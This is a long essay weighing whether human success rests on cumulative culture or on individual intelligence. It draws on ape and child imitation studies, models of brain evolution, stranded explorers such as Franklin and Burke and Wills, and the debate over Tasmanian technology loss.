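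Young children also accumulate little culture among themselves. In *Young children fail to generate an additive ratchet effect*, Reindl and Tennie (2018) had children build towers in chains, with each child seeing what earlier children had built. The chains produced nothing beyond what a child could build alone. Young children are very good at learning an existing culture, but adding to one is a different skill.

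### Copying useless steps

In some experiments, chimpanzees seem to behave more sensibly than children. *Causal knowledge and imitation/emulation switching in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and children* (Horner and Whiten, 2005) describes an experiment in which a demonstrator showed 12 young chimpanzees how to get food out of a box with a metal tool. The demonstrator first poked the tool into a hole in the top, where a barrier kept it from reaching the food, and then into a hole in the front, where the food was. Some chimpanzees started with an opaque box that hid the barrier, and typically about 59 percent of their pokes went into the useless top hole. When they moved on to a transparent box, this fell to about 6 percent.

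Children of three and four copied the useless pokes with both boxes, even though the experimenter had told them to do whatever they thought necessary and had left the room. The children were close in age to most of the chimpanzees, so the usual objection to comparing toddlers with older apes does not apply.

Psychologists call this behavior overimitation, and *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation* reports that researchers have found no sign of it in chimpanzees, bonobos or orangutans. According to *Is the Cultural Transmission of Irrelevant Tool Actions in Adult Humans*, adults copy useless steps more faithfully than preschoolers do. *Social Learning in the Real-World* describes a test on people who did not know they were in an experiment. Of the 100 who had watched a demonstration, 84 performed at least some of the useless actions, compared with 18 of the 121 who had not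 seen one.

This habit makes sense for a species that depends on practices that work for reasons people can't easily see, such as leaching manioc. Chimpanzees have few such practices, so they risk little by relying on their own observations.

But overimitation in childhood is not universal. *Cultural Variation in the Use of Overimitation by the Aka and Ngandu* (Berl and Hewlett, 2015) reports a similar test in the Central African Republic with the Aka, who are hunter-gatherers, and their farming neighbors, the Ngandu. Among the Aka children who got the reward, 60 percent used their own method instead of imitating the demonstrator, compared with 15 percent of Ngandu children, 11 percent of Aka adults, and no Western children of similar age. Only 19 Aka children saw the demonstration. Still, Aka children grow up to master a forager's skills, so children don't need to copy pointless steps faithfully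 at age five to inherit a culture.

### Apes in human homes, and the size of the brain

If access to human culture were enough, an ape raised in a human household should become much more like a human. In the 1930s the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg raised an infant chimpanzee named Gua alongside their own son. Gua learned to eat with a spoon and respond to spoken requests, but never learned to talk. Kanzi, a bonobo who grew up among researchers, went further, learning to communicate with symbols on a keyboard and to follow many requests in spoken English. Henrich and Tennie report that apes raised this way are generally the best at learning from others, ahead of zoo and sanctuary apes and far ahead of those that grew up deprived.

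Upbringing therefore makes a real difference to an ape's abilities, but no ape has come close to a human's range of skills. A child needs only ordinary family life to learn a language. The apes had similar company and often far more deliberate teaching, so something in the human brain must account for the difference. But a human brain alone does not seem to be enough. Herrmann and colleagues expect that a child who grew up outside any human culture would develop few distinctively human skills.

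The most obvious difference between human and great ape brains is size. Human brains are roughly three times as large, and fossils show that most of this growth happened over the past four million years. Brain tissue uses a lot of energy, so natural selection is unlikely to have kept enlarging the brain unless the extra tissue did something useful. However, the fossils don't show what the benefit was, and brain size is a poor guide to success within the human family. Neanderthals had brains about as large as those of modern humans, but they never spread over the globe and eventually disappeared. *Homo floresiensis*, a small human relative from Indonesia, apparently made stone tools with a brain no bigger than a chimpanzee's.

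The Neanderthal case is weaker evidence for culture than it seems. Neanderthals had heavier bodies and differently shaped brains than modern humans, so brains of equal volume may not have given them equal ability. They also made tools and controlled fire, so they had a culture of their own. Their extinction suggests that a large brain is not enough for dominance, but it doesn't show what they lacked.

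Some anthropologists believe that human brains have shrunk since the last ice age. Jeremy DeSilva and colleagues argued in 2021 that the decline began only about 3,000 years ago, and suggested that people needed less brain once they could store knowledge collectively. Brian Villmoare and Mark Grabowski reanalyzed the data a year later and found no such decline. If brains shrank, they did so while human power was growing fast, which would fit the cultural account. But brains might have shrunk along with bodies, and the evidence is too disputed to rely on heavily.

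### Is cumulative culture uniquely human?

The answer depends partly on how cumulative culture is defined. Reindl and colleagues note that some researchers call a culture cumulative whenever behavior improves through repeated innovation and copying. Others use the stricter definition followed so far, which also requires a result that no individual could reach alone. Japanese macaques meet the looser standard. Over 60 years their ways of washing food grew more efficient, and some now dig a separate pool for rinsing potatoes. But a single clever macaque might have thought of digging a pool without the earlier methods.

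Chimpanzee nut-cracking is a harder case. The chimpanzee puts a nut on one stone and hits it with another, hard enough to break the shell without crushing the kernel. Stewart-Williams doubts that one chimpanzee invented all of this at once and thinks the practice more likely developed in small steps, though this is a guess because nobody saw it develop.

Two experiments in 2024 tested the stricter standard. Alice Bridges and colleagues, in *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone*, gave bees a box with sugar inside. To reach the sugar, a bee had to push one tab aside before it could turn another. No bee worked this out alone, but some learned it from trained bees. Edwin van Leeuwen and colleagues, in *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, left a box of peanuts with chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Zambia. To open it, a chimpanzee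 had to fetch a ball, hold a drawer open and put the ball inside. None succeeded in three months. The researchers then trained one chimpanzee in each of two groups, and others learned from them.

These animals learned something that they had failed to discover, which many researchers had thought only humans could do. The chimpanzee result also supports Victoria Horner, who responded to the earlier puzzle-box study by telling Discover, in *Why humans stand on giant shoulders, but chimps and monkeys don't*, that chimpanzees have the right elements for cumulative culture but need more time and more demonstrations. In both of the 2024 experiments, however, humans invented the behavior. Bridges and colleagues had to give the demonstrator bees a temporary reward for the first step, because the bees would not learn it otherwise. So the experiments show that bees and chimpanzees can learn a behavior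 they could not invent themselves, but not that they ever build up such a behavior on their own.

In *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative* (2024), Thomas Morgan and Marcus Feldman proposed a different dividing line: animal traditions can accumulate improvements but soon reach a limit, while human culture can apparently keep going. Potato washing, for example, can improve only until the potatoes are clean. In *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission* (2025), Colagè and d'Errico draw a related distinction between getting better at exploiting one natural phenomenon and bringing in new ones. The Inuit bowyers brought in a new one when they backed their bows with sinew.

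Open-endedness seems to describe what sets humans apart better than accumulation alone, because humans could still be unique in this way even if some other species also accumulate culture. But it doesn't particularly favor the cultural school. Morgan and Feldman suspect that animals are limited partly by how they think, for instance by trouble planning long sequences with goals inside other goals. If so, humans can keep accumulating culture partly because individual humans plan better.

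### The cultural brain hypothesis

Michael Muthukrishna, Henrich and colleagues have tried to explain large brains and culture together in a mathematical model, which they call the cultural brain hypothesis. Basava, Bendixen and colleagues (2026), in *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods*, set out its assumptions:

1. Larger brains are costly, because they need more calories and take longer to develop. Other things being equal, an animal does best with the smallest brain it can manage with.
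2. A larger brain can hold and manage more adaptive knowledge, meaning information that helps an animal survive or breed, such as where to find food or how to avoid predators.
3. Animals with more adaptive knowledge live longer or have more offspring.

Brains should therefore grow until the benefit of extra knowledge no longer outweighs the burden of extra tissue. They should grow larger in places rich in calories, because knowing how to open a nut is more useful where there are plenty of nuts. An animal can learn by itself or from others, and if copying is accurate, learning from others fills a large brain with much less effort. Its young then benefit from a longer childhood and from having more individuals to learn from. As the group learns more, an even larger brain becomes worthwhile.

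Most conditions in the simulations favored animals that learned mainly on their own. A small range favored animals that learned mainly from others, and only a narrow part of that range produced a takeoff, in which brains and culture kept driving each other's growth. For a takeoff, copying had to be accurate compared with what individuals could find out alone. Learners also needed access to others who differed in how much they knew, because choosing whom to copy doesn't help if everyone knows the same things. Finally, the environment had to be one where knowledge yielded enough food to support the brain. If these conditions are right, they help explain why only one surviving lineage took this path.

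They also imply that somebody has to discover things worth copying, but that animals that discover everything easily have less reason to copy. Chimpanzees' copying may have stayed too inaccurate to make a larger brain worthwhile, however well they reasoned.

The model reproduces known relationships among primates between brain size, group size, social learning and length of childhood. Later data on whales and dolphins were sparser but also consistent with the model, with the largest brains in species that live in mid-sized groups. Basava and colleagues tested the model on octopuses, squid and cuttlefish. These animals have large brains for invertebrates, but most live largely alone, die after breeding once and sometimes eat each other. The model predicts that brain size in such animals depends on habitat and not on social life. Across 79 species, those in shallow water or on the seafloor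 had larger brains, and brain size was unrelated to measures of sociability.

Basava and colleagues registered their predictions in advance, which makes the result more convincing. But they present it as a correlation that other ecological theories would also predict. A theory that can explain large brains in both sociable and solitary animals is also rather hard to refute. None of these tests covers the human takeoff, and no other living species has had one to compare it with.

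González-Forero (2024), in *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size*, used a different model of human brains, based on the energy needed to grow and maintain a brain. It reproduced the brain and body sizes of seven human ancestors and relatives. Brains reached modern human size only if individuals faced mostly ecological problems, such as finding food alone, and if further learning kept bringing benefits well into a skilled person's life. Competition between individuals set off arms races in brain size but did not produce a stable, human-sized brain. Cooperation made brains smaller because individuals could rely on their partners' brains.

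González-Forero interprets the continuing benefit of learning as a sign of cumulative culture, since a skilled person can keep learning only if others have left enough to learn. But the model doesn't explicitly include culture, and something else might keep learning worthwhile. Taken at face value, the model partly supports both schools, because individuals have hard problems to solve and a large stock of knowledge to solve them with.

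### Are the skills for culture themselves learned?

These models assume that genes supply the ability to learn from others. In *Cognitive Gadgets* (2018), Cecilia Heyes argues instead that imitation, mind-reading and language are cultural products that children acquire from the people around them, much as they learn to read. Writing is far too recent for humans to have evolved genes for literacy, yet literate people read without effort. In her view, genes make human babies more tolerant of company than apes, more attentive to faces and voices, and better at learning and remembering in general, and culture builds the specialized skills from these modest differences.

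*The cultural evolution of teaching* extends the same idea, arguing that children learn to teach by taking part in lessons, using general abilities such as self-control and learning from reward. It points to wide differences between societies in how adults teach. The Aka children who skipped the useless steps fit this picture well, and the archaeological record fits it to a degree. Colagè and d'Errico judged how people would have had to pass on each of 103 practices from the Old Stone Age. They found that more demanding forms of teaching appeared along with more complex practices, with some kind of open explanation by at least 600,000 years ago. They think behavior can change in this way without genetic change. However, their dates depend on modern judgments about how hard ancient skills were to learn.

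Apes raised in human homes are the obvious difficulty for Heyes, because they received many of the lessons that children receive but did not acquire the same skills. Heyes can reasonably answer that they lacked the human temperament and our greater powers of learning and memory. But this answer makes the capacity for culture depend on something very like general intelligence.

Other evidence links individual intelligence to learning from others. Sumatran orangutans are more sociable in the wild than Bornean ones, so they have more chances to learn from each other. Forss, Willems and colleagues (2016), in *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species*, compared the two species in zoos, under similar conditions, and found the Sumatrans better at solving problems. They infer that selection for learning from others also improves learning alone, although the species may differ for many other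 reasons. Wilks, Rafetseder and colleagues, in *Cognitive prerequisites for cumulative culture are context-dependent*, had 154 children aged three to six search for treasure after watching a puppet search. The children's potential to build on the puppet's efforts depended on their cognitive abilities and on how demanding the information was to use. Osiurak and Reynaud similarly claim that copying tools depends on technical reasoning.

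Some animals are intelligent without having much capacity for culture. An octopus has a large brain but almost nobody to learn from, and a chimpanzee shown how to open a transparent box reasons well but copies little. In humans, the two capacities draw on much of the same brain and probably evolved together, so it makes little sense to ask which one accounts for the success of the species as a whole. But we can still answer the narrower question of how much an adult with a full-sized brain and a good education can achieve in a place where nobody has passed on the local knowledge.

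## What do the lost European explorers show?

Boyd and colleagues think history has run this test many times. In what they call the lost European explorer experiment, a party gets stranded where local people live well, tries desperately to feed itself, and dies or barely survives. Survivors often owe their lives to the locals' hospitality. Three mid-nineteenth-century expeditions show how strong this evidence is.

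### Franklin and Amundsen at King William Island

Sir John Franklin left England in 1845 with two ships and 128 men to find the Northwest Passage, the sea route around the top of North America. He knew the Arctic, and his expedition was as well equipped as any earlier British polar expedition, with food for three years. In 1846 ice trapped the ships off King William Island, in what is now northern Canada. In 1859 searchers found a note on the island in which the officers had recorded that Franklin died in June 1847 and that the 105 men still alive left the ships in April 1848 to escape on foot. All of them died, mainly of starvation and scurvy, and lead from their food tins may have contributed.

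The Netsilik Inuit had lived for centuries in the area, where winter temperatures average between −25 and −35 °C. They made their winter clothes from the skins of caribou killed in autumn, when the fur is just thick enough. They entered their snow houses through a tunnel lower than the main room and lined the walls with skins, so the room could reach 10 to 20 °C while the snow behind the skins stayed near freezing.

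In winter they lived mainly on seals. A seal keeps several breathing holes open through the ice, so the hunters spread out to watch as many as they could, in places where snow muffled their steps. A hunter opened the icy crust over a hole, sniffed to check that a seal still used it, and felt the shape of the chamber below with a curved piece of antler. Then he covered most of the hole again, fixed a bit of down over the gap and stood still in the dark, sometimes for hours. When the down moved, he struck with all his weight. The harpoon's head came off in the seal but stayed tied to a line, which he held until the animal tired. Sailors who didn't know these methods could have gone all winter without seeing a seal, even when there were seals under the ice they walked on.

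In 1903 the Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen came to the same island with six companions and stayed for two winters. He sought out the Netsilik, who taught him to make skin clothing, hunt seals and manage dog sleds. His party survived both winters and later completed the first voyage through the Passage.

Boyd and colleagues stress that Franklin's men had two years to use their intelligence. But for most of that time they had ships to live in and food in the hold, so they had little reason to learn to hunt seals. By the time they needed the skill, many were probably already ill. Amundsen could learn from the Netsilik while he still had plenty of supplies.

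He also had only seven people to feed. Boyd and colleagues call the island rich in game, and note that the name of its main harbor means "lots of fat." But they also describe the region as harsh and unproductive even by Arctic standards, and the people there lived in small groups. A hundred Netsilik arriving together on foot in April might have gone hungry too. Inuit later told the American explorer Charles Francis Hall that a few families had met a large party of starving white men, given them some seal meat and left the next morning. The families could not have fed so many people for long.

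A common explanation for the disaster is that British prejudice kept the men from copying the Inuit. Cavell (2009), in *Going native in the north*, doubts this. No detailed records of the expedition survive to show what the men thought or tried, so Cavell studied what British newspapers and magazines printed during the search for them. In the early 1850s most of these writers assumed that Franklin's men had adopted the Inuit way of life to survive, and they saw no shame in it. That makes a general taboo unlikely, though what journalists wrote in London is only indirect evidence about sailors in the Arctic. The dispute matters mainly for the comparison with Amundsen. Even if the crews did refuse to learn from the Inuit, they still had every reason to invent their own ways to survive, and apparently failed to.

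### Burke and Wills at Cooper's Creek

The Australian case is better documented, because William John Wills kept a journal and one man survived to answer questions. In December 1860 Wills, Robert O'Hara Burke, John King and Charles Gray set out from a base camp at Cooper's Creek, in the desert interior, to cross to the north coast with six camels and a horse. They took food for twelve weeks, but the trip lasted four months. Gray died on the way back. When the other three reached the camp on April 21, 1861, their support party had just left, after burying about 100 kilograms of food for them. They tried to reach the nearest outpost, 240 kilometers away at Mount Hopeless, but could not find a way through the desert, and their last two camels died.

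Phoenix (2017), in *More like a picnic party*, reconstructs what happened next. The Yandruwandha lived along the creek and gave the explorers fish and bread made from nardoo, a fern that grows on flats near the water. In early May, Burke and Wills spent a night in a Yandruwandha camp and ate until they could eat no more. Wills thought the three explorers could now manage by trapping birds and rats, making nardoo bread, and visiting their hosts when they wanted fish.

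But the explorers didn't know how to find nardoo. Wills had apparently seen its hard little spore cases in the camp, but he went out looking for a tree. When Burke and King went back to ask, the Yandruwandha had moved on, as they did every few days. The explorers didn't discover how the plant grew until May 17. Preparing nardoo was women's work, and the Yandruwandha gave the explorers finished bread because they were guests, not to hide anything from them. The explorers couldn't make it clear that they wanted to see how to find the plant.

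At the end of May, Wills met the Yandruwandha again, and they fed him as generously as before. While he was away, others brought fish to Burke and King, and one man took an oilcloth from their shelter. It was one of the party's two waterproof sheets, and the nights were cold. Burke fired over the man's head and got it back. That evening the Yandruwandha returned with more fish. Burke knocked the nets out of their hands and told King to shoot, and the Yandruwandha ran off. King later explained that Burke feared they would always be at the camp if he was too friendly.

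Wills went back alone to try living with the Yandruwandha. They fed him for a few days and then signaled that he should leave. On June 7 he brought Burke and King to camp across the water from them, but the Yandruwandha had gone. Burke and Wills died about four weeks later.

King survived because the Yandruwandha fed him, whereas Amundsen learned to do what his hosts did. King was 23, had been in Australia for a year and had few bush skills. He found the Yandruwandha around the end of July. After four days they told him to go, but he pretended not to understand and followed them. He treated a woman's infected arm, and she came to regard him as the spirit of her dead son and supplied him with fish and nardoo until a rescue party arrived in September.

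### Did badly prepared nardoo kill them?

Henrich and McElreath write in *The Evolution of Cultural Evolution* that Burke and Wills died "poisoned and starved" because they did not know how to process nardoo. The plant contains an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1, and a lack of B1 causes beriberi. On this account, the explorers adopted the food but missed the step that made it safe, which would be another case of causal opacity, like cassava.

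Phoenix shows that the story is shaky. Its two versions contradict each other. In 1982 Bergin argued that the Yandruwandha made nardoo safe by baking it, while the explorers ate it as raw porridge. In 1994 the biochemists John Earl and Barry McCleary argued that baking does little to the enzyme, that the Yandruwandha protected themselves by mixing the flour with plenty of water, and that the explorers went wrong by baking it. An eyewitness in 1861 described the Yandruwandha baking nardoo into cakes, and Benny Kerwin, the last speaker of their language, described them eating it with water from a mussel shell. They evidently ate it both baked and with water, and they gave it to the explorers in both forms.

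A lack of vitamin B1 may well have weakened the men, but Phoenix points out that Wills's low pulse and clear mind don't fit beriberi very well. Near the end, Wills wrote that "starvation on nardoo is by no means very unpleasant," apart from the weakness. Hunger alone could explain a lot. Each man was eating 600 to 750 grams of nardoo a day. A chemist who analyzed a small sample in 1985 measured 128 kilocalories per 100 grams, so this supplied only about 770 to 960 kilocalories. Each man would have needed roughly 2.2 kilograms a day to get enough energy.

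If so, a secret recipe mattered less than gathering and preparing food quickly and eating a varied diet. Yandruwandha women swept the spore cases up with brooms of cane grass, while the explorers probably picked them up one by one. The explorers also found pounding nardoo so slow that they mixed it half and half with flour while their flour lasted. The Yandruwandha had nets, and ate fish and rats as well. A committee in Melbourne asked King why the explorers had not obtained nets. He replied that they did not need them, because they forced the Yandruwandha to hand over fish.

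Life on the creek was not easy for the Yandruwandha either. Phoenix notes that even in a good season like that of 1861, they relied on nardoo, a poor food that takes a lot of work, though some modern writers call the area a land of plenty. They lived there reasonably well because they had many ways of getting food and knew when to move.

### Strain's party in the Darien

The third case took place in a less hostile climate. In 1854 Lieutenant Isaac Strain led 27 Americans into the rainforest of the Darien, in Panama, to look for a canal route. *How Culture Made Us Uniquely Human* (Henrich, 2023) describes how these experienced frontiersmen ignored advice from the local Cuna people and soon ran out of food. When their fishhook broke, they could not make a working replacement, and their attempts to make spears, fish traps and canoes also failed. They tried to keep in touch by firing guns, but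 the forest absorbed the high-pitched sound. The Cuna used drums, because low notes carry farther among trees.

The men poisoned themselves repeatedly, once with a toad, and lived mostly on palm nuts, whose acid ate away their teeth. Six died, and a British survey team with Cuna guides and canoes rescued the rest.

Henrich finds this striking because human ancestors foraged in the tropics for about two million years, so a tropical forest should suit humans if any environment does. But Strain's men were lost for a couple of months at most and were moving most of the time. Nobody would expect them to learn to live off a rainforest that quickly, and 21 of the 27 survived. Their failure to make a decent fishhook is stronger evidence, because they knew what they needed.

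Henrich adds that monkeys from some other forest would outlast humans in the Darien, despite their smaller brains. Some retellings of the explorer argument use Burke's camels in the same way. Victorian Collections' *Burke and Wills* recounts that some of the camels on the trip to the coast strayed, and that the men abandoned others and ate the last ones, so these camels did not thrive while the men starved, as the retellings claim. Camels in general have done very well in Australia, where feral herds now roam the outback, but they can live on desert plants that humans can't digest. Henrich explains that cooking has left humans with weak jaws, small stomachs and short colons. These comparisons mostly show that human bodies depend on tools and prepared food. This supports the case for culture but is weak evidence about how much intelligence can achieve.

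### The argument and its weak points

We can set out the inference from these cases as follows:

1. The explorers were at least as intelligent as the local people, and they badly wanted to live.
2. They had time to learn how to feed themselves.
3. They failed in places where local people lived well.
4. The main difference between the two groups was the local people's inherited knowledge.
5. Human intelligence therefore does not replace inherited knowledge.

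The first and third premises are fairly safe, but the second is weak. Strain's men had weeks, Burke and Wills had about ten weeks after returning to the creek, and Franklin's crews had two years but lived on their stores for most of that time. Starving men are also poor experimenters, because they can't spend a week on a fish trap that may not work, and each failure leaves them weaker for the next attempt.

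The fourth premise leaves out other differences. The explorers were sick or exhausted, and Franklin's party was far too large. Leadership mattered too. The BBC's *How do people learn to cook a poisonous plant safely?* blames poor leadership, bad planning and misfortune for the trouble at Cooper's Creek, and a more tactful man than Burke might have kept the party fed until help came. But Burke's character can't explain everything, because Wills was friendly to the Yandruwandha, wrote down several dozen of their words, and still died at about the same time from the same diet.

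The cases are also famous because they ended badly. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, introducing his interview with Henrich, says marooned explorers "regularly starved to death" where foragers had thrived. To know how often this happened, we would need a list of all stranded parties, including those that coped and went home without becoming famous. Boyd and colleagues mention many cases but don't provide such a list.

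### Stranded parties that survived

Two shipwrecks in 1864 come close to a controlled comparison. In January the schooner *Grafton* ran aground in the Auckland Islands, a cold, wet and uninhabited group south of New Zealand. Its five men built a hut and lived largely on sea lions for a year and a half. One of them, François Raynal, made soap and built a forge with sealskin bellows. The men used tools from the forge to strengthen their small boat. Three of them then sailed it to New Zealand and sent help for the other two, so all five survived.

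In May the *Invercauld* struck the other end of the same island. Nineteen men got ashore, but only three were alive when a ship found them a year later. The two groups never met. Neither had any local people to learn from, so local knowledge can't explain the difference. The *Grafton* men had a wreck close at hand to strip for wood, canvas and iron, and they worked together much better. Improvisation saved lives here, but Raynal brought the ideas for the forge and soap with him. He was unusually good at making them work with what he had. Sea lions are also much easier to hunt than seals under the ice.

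Four Russian hunters are an even closer match to the Arctic cases. In 1743 they went ashore on an island in Svalbard and lost their ship to the ice. They had an axe, a knife, a kettle, and a musket with powder for twelve shots. When the powder ran out, they hammered iron they found in driftwood into spearheads and killed a polar bear. They used its tendons to string a driftwood bow. Three were still alive when a ship found them six years later.

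These men made a working Arctic bow with no one to teach them, which suggests that a small group can sometimes recreate part of what a forager's toolkit does. But they came from the White Sea coast, where people had hunted in the far north for generations, and they moved into a hut that earlier Russian hunters had built. One of them had wintered in Svalbard before and knew ways to prevent scurvy. The man who died was the only one who refused to drink reindeer blood, which the others took as a remedy.

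These survivors make the original argument more precise. Nobody relied on intelligence alone. Even Franklin's crews had inherited the knowledge of a maritime nation, but it was the wrong knowledge for living on the ice without a ship. The parties that did well were small enough to live on the game they found, and they either brought knowledge that suited the place or could adapt what they had.

### How much follows from the cases?

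The weak conclusion is that average human intelligence and a few years are not enough to replace what local people have inherited. The cases support this fairly well, despite their problems. Franklin's men did not come close to matching Netsilik skill, and even the Russians in Svalbard built up only a small part of an Arctic people's toolkit. Boyd makes nearly the same point in *Culture*, an essay for the Leakey Foundation, where he writes that two years was not enough time for Franklin's crews to acquire the local knowledge.

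The explorers and the locals had much the same brains, so the cases can't show what a much more intelligent person would have done, or whether knowledge or intelligence matters more. They therefore don't establish the strong conclusion that no intelligence, however great, would have been enough. Boyd comes close to that conclusion in the same essay, where he says that it would be impossible for any individual to invent the whole Inuit way of life, which is very likely true of humans. Henrich told CIFAR, a Canadian research organization, that intelligence "isn't the whole story, or the most important part of the story." The explorers are good evidence that intelligence isn't the whole story, but not that it isn't the most important part.

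Greater intelligence would have helped with some of the obstacles more than others. Wills had seen nardoo in the camp and still needed more than a week to find it growing around him. A sharper observer might have found it in an afternoon, thought of gathering it with a broom, and worked out how to make a net like those he had seen. Intelligence would have helped less with learning how seals behave under the ice, which requires watching them, or with detecting a slow poison like the cyanide in cassava, whose effects appear only over time. No amount of thought would have made King William Island feed a hundred men in April, or given Burke and Wills the strength to gather three times as much nardoo by hand.

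## Do larger and better connected populations build more complex technology?

The stranded explorers had never learned the skills they needed, but some peoples seem to have lost skills their own ancestors had, and then gone without them for generations. Members of the cultural school explain such losses by treating a population as a collective brain, a single problem-solving system whose output depends on its size, how well connected its members are and how accurately they learn from each other. On this view, a people that shrinks or becomes isolated can lose technology even if its members are as intelligent as ever.

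### Tasmania and the Polar Inuit

People walked to Tasmania from mainland Australia about 34,000 years ago, when the sea was lower. Between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago the sea rose and cut them off, and they remained isolated until Europeans began arriving in the eighteenth century. According to Henrich's *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004), the Tasmanian toolkit then had about 24 items. The men hunted and fought with one-piece spears, rocks and throwing clubs. Aboriginal Australians 200 kilometers to the north had nearly all the Tasmanian tools and hundreds more, including boomerangs, spear-throwers, nets and sewn bark canoes.

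The Tasmanians' ancestors had some tools that their descendants lacked. At Rocky Cape, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools from 7,000 years ago, but only one for every fifteen from 4,000 years ago. Bone tools disappeared about 3,500 years ago. People had probably used some of them to make warm clothing, whereas the Tasmanians whom Europeans met wore wallaby skins over their shoulders and smeared grease on their bare skin. Fish bones disappear from the sites at about the same time as bone tools, and these later Tasmanians were disgusted by the idea of eating fish. One archaeologist has suggested that the early fish bones came from the stomachs of butchered seals. Henrich answers that seal bones continue after the fish bones stop, and that his argument does not depend on fishing.

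The Polar Inuit of northwestern Greenland lost tools much faster. In the 1820s an epidemic killed many of their older people, and the survivors could not make kayaks, bows or fishing spears again until Inuit from Baffin Island arrived about forty years later and taught them how. The survivors must have remembered the tools, and they took them up again when they could, so the tools were evidently still useful. But the loss may have depended more on who died than on how many, because a small group has only a few expert kayak builders and one epidemic can kill them all.

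### How a smaller population can lose a skill

Henrich attributes gradual losses to errors in copying. Suppose *N* people make arrows, and every beginner in the next generation tries to copy the best of them. Most beginners fall short because they miss details, misremember or have bad luck, but a few do better than the person they copied. Henrich uses α (alpha) for how far a typical beginner falls short and β (beta) for how widely the beginners' results vary. Skills that are hard to learn by watching have a high α compared with β.

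He assumes that the results follow a Gumbel distribution, which looks like a bell curve with a longer tail on the high side. The change in average skill over one generation is then a gain minus a loss:

1. The best of *N* people is on average β ln *N* better than the average person, where ln is the natural logarithm. Beginners gain this much by copying the best person instead of an average one.
2. The average beginner ends up α − 0.577β below the person copied. The most common shortfall is α, but a few very good results raise the average by 0.577β. (The 0.577 is a mathematical constant that comes with the distribution.)

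Subtracting the loss from the gain gives the change in average skill:

Δz = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

Skill stays level when this is zero, which happens at a critical population of e^(α/β − 0.577), where e is about 2.718. The critical population is about 1,700 people if α/β is 8, and about 4,500 if it is 9. The table shows what happens to three skills when the number of people who can learn from each other falls from 4,000 to 1,000. The changes are per generation, in units of β.

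| α/β | Critical population | Change with 4,000 people | Change with 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | about 600 | +1.9 | +0.5 |
| 8 | about 1,700 | +0.9 | −0.5 |
| 9 | about 4,500 | −0.1 | −1.5 |

In the middle row, a beginner has about one chance in 3,000 of matching the person copied. With 4,000 beginners, at least one will probably succeed, and the next generation can copy that person. If there are only 1,000, probably none will, so in most generations the best arrow maker is a little worse than the best in the generation before.

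Henrich worked from an estimate of 4,000 Tasmanians when Europeans arrived. Men and women did different work, and he left out children and older people who rarely take up new practices, leaving about 800 possible learners for each skill. By the formula, 800 people can maintain a skill with a ratio of up to about 7.3. Before the sea rose, the Tasmanians' ancestors belonged to a larger network that reached into southern Australia.

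This would explain why a people can lose hard skills while improving easier ones. Tasmanian stone tools became smaller and finer during the millennia when bone tools disappeared. It would also explain why lost skills stay lost. A gifted person may reinvent one, but it fades again if too few others copy it well. However, Henrich had no measurements of α or β for any real tool, so the critical population sizes only illustrate how the model works.

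### From worse arrows to simpler tools

The formula describes how well people practice a skill, not how complex the skill is. Andersson and Read (2016), in *The Evolution of Cultural Complexity*, point out that Henrich connects the two by informal argument. He has to assume that people give up a skill once they do it badly enough, and that they already have skills of every difficulty up to the limit that their numbers can support. If they had only easy skills, their population could fall by half without their losing any tools.

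A skill may also get easier to copy as it declines. If cruder bone points are easier to copy, α falls, and the decline could stop while the points are still useful. Andersson and Read conclude that population size can't be the main cause of cultural complexity, though it may be one of several.

Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, add that people can respond to a loss of skill in many ways. In their example, a group catches 100 fish a day with nets, then 90 after disease kills some of its best fishers. The group might switch to simple hand lines, as Henrich's argument requires. But it now has fewer people to feed, so it might keep using the nets. It could also store more food, trade with neighbors, or spend more time practicing. This objection is strongest when the loss is moderate. It applies less well to the Polar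 Inuit, who apparently had nobody left to show them how to build a kayak.

### Did Tasmanian technology decline?

Vaesen and colleagues argue that bone points are the only kind of artifact Tasmanians are known to have given up. Making one took a few simple actions, such as breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on a rough stone. Long after the points disappeared, Tasmanians were still weaving baskets, building waterproof shelters, mining ochre and making necklaces of pierced shells. They also passed on a large repertoire of songs, dances and stories. If a small population loses its hardest skills first, bone points should have outlasted most of these other skills.

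That is a serious problem for the model. A defender could say that the hard skill was sewing warm clothes and that the bone tools went out of use along with it, but clothing rarely survives for archaeologists to find. The dates are also a problem, because bone tools remained in use for at least 6,000 years after Tasmania became an island, and many other things could have changed in that time. The two sides also disagree about the same boats, which Vaesen and colleagues call seaworthy bark canoes and Henrich calls crude rafts that women sometimes towed by swimming alongside.

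Some archaeologists think the Tasmanians didn't need the missing tools. Henrich replies by comparing them with the foragers of Tierra del Fuego, at the southern tip of South America, who lived in a similar but colder climate and also ate seals, shellfish and birds. The Fuegians had bows, seal nets, bird snares, barbed fishing spears, sewn capes and canoes with proper paddles. Making one of their bone-tipped arrows took 14 steps and seven tools. They were at least twice as numerous as the Tasmanians and had contact with larger groups to the north. That contact probably mattered more than their numbers, because doubling the population adds only 0.7β per generation in Henrich's formula.

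The Fuegian comparison is better evidence than the bone points. It suggests that isolated people can go without useful tools for a very long time, whether or not they ever had them. But the two places have different histories. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, their 2016 reply to Vaesen and colleagues, leave the details of Tasmania for a separate paper and stress that it is only one case among many.

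### Whom do people copy?

Henrich assumed that everyone learns from the most skilled person, although he recognized that few beginners could find the best arrow maker among a thousand people. He chose this assumption because it makes skills easier to preserve. If a small population loses skills even when everyone learns from the best, it should lose them faster when people choose worse teachers.

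Vaesen and colleagues ran simulations that replaced this assumption. When everybody copied a parent, or everybody copied the most common behavior, population size did not affect skill. When people copied at random, population size affected skill only within a certain range of sizes. Vaesen and colleagues also cite several studies of small-scale societies in which children learned mainly from their parents.

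In their reply, Henrich and colleagues point out that the 2004 article had already covered learning from parents. If people copy the best person only some of the time and a parent otherwise, skill changes more slowly but the critical population stays the same. Size stops mattering only if nobody copies a more skilled person. Henrich and colleagues say the studies Vaesen and colleagues cite fit a two-stage pattern, in which children first learn from a parent and later switch if they see somebody who does better. Aka foragers, for example, learn from great hunters and respected shamans. Henrich and colleagues also list later models that start from quite different assumptions but still find that size or connection matters under some conditions.

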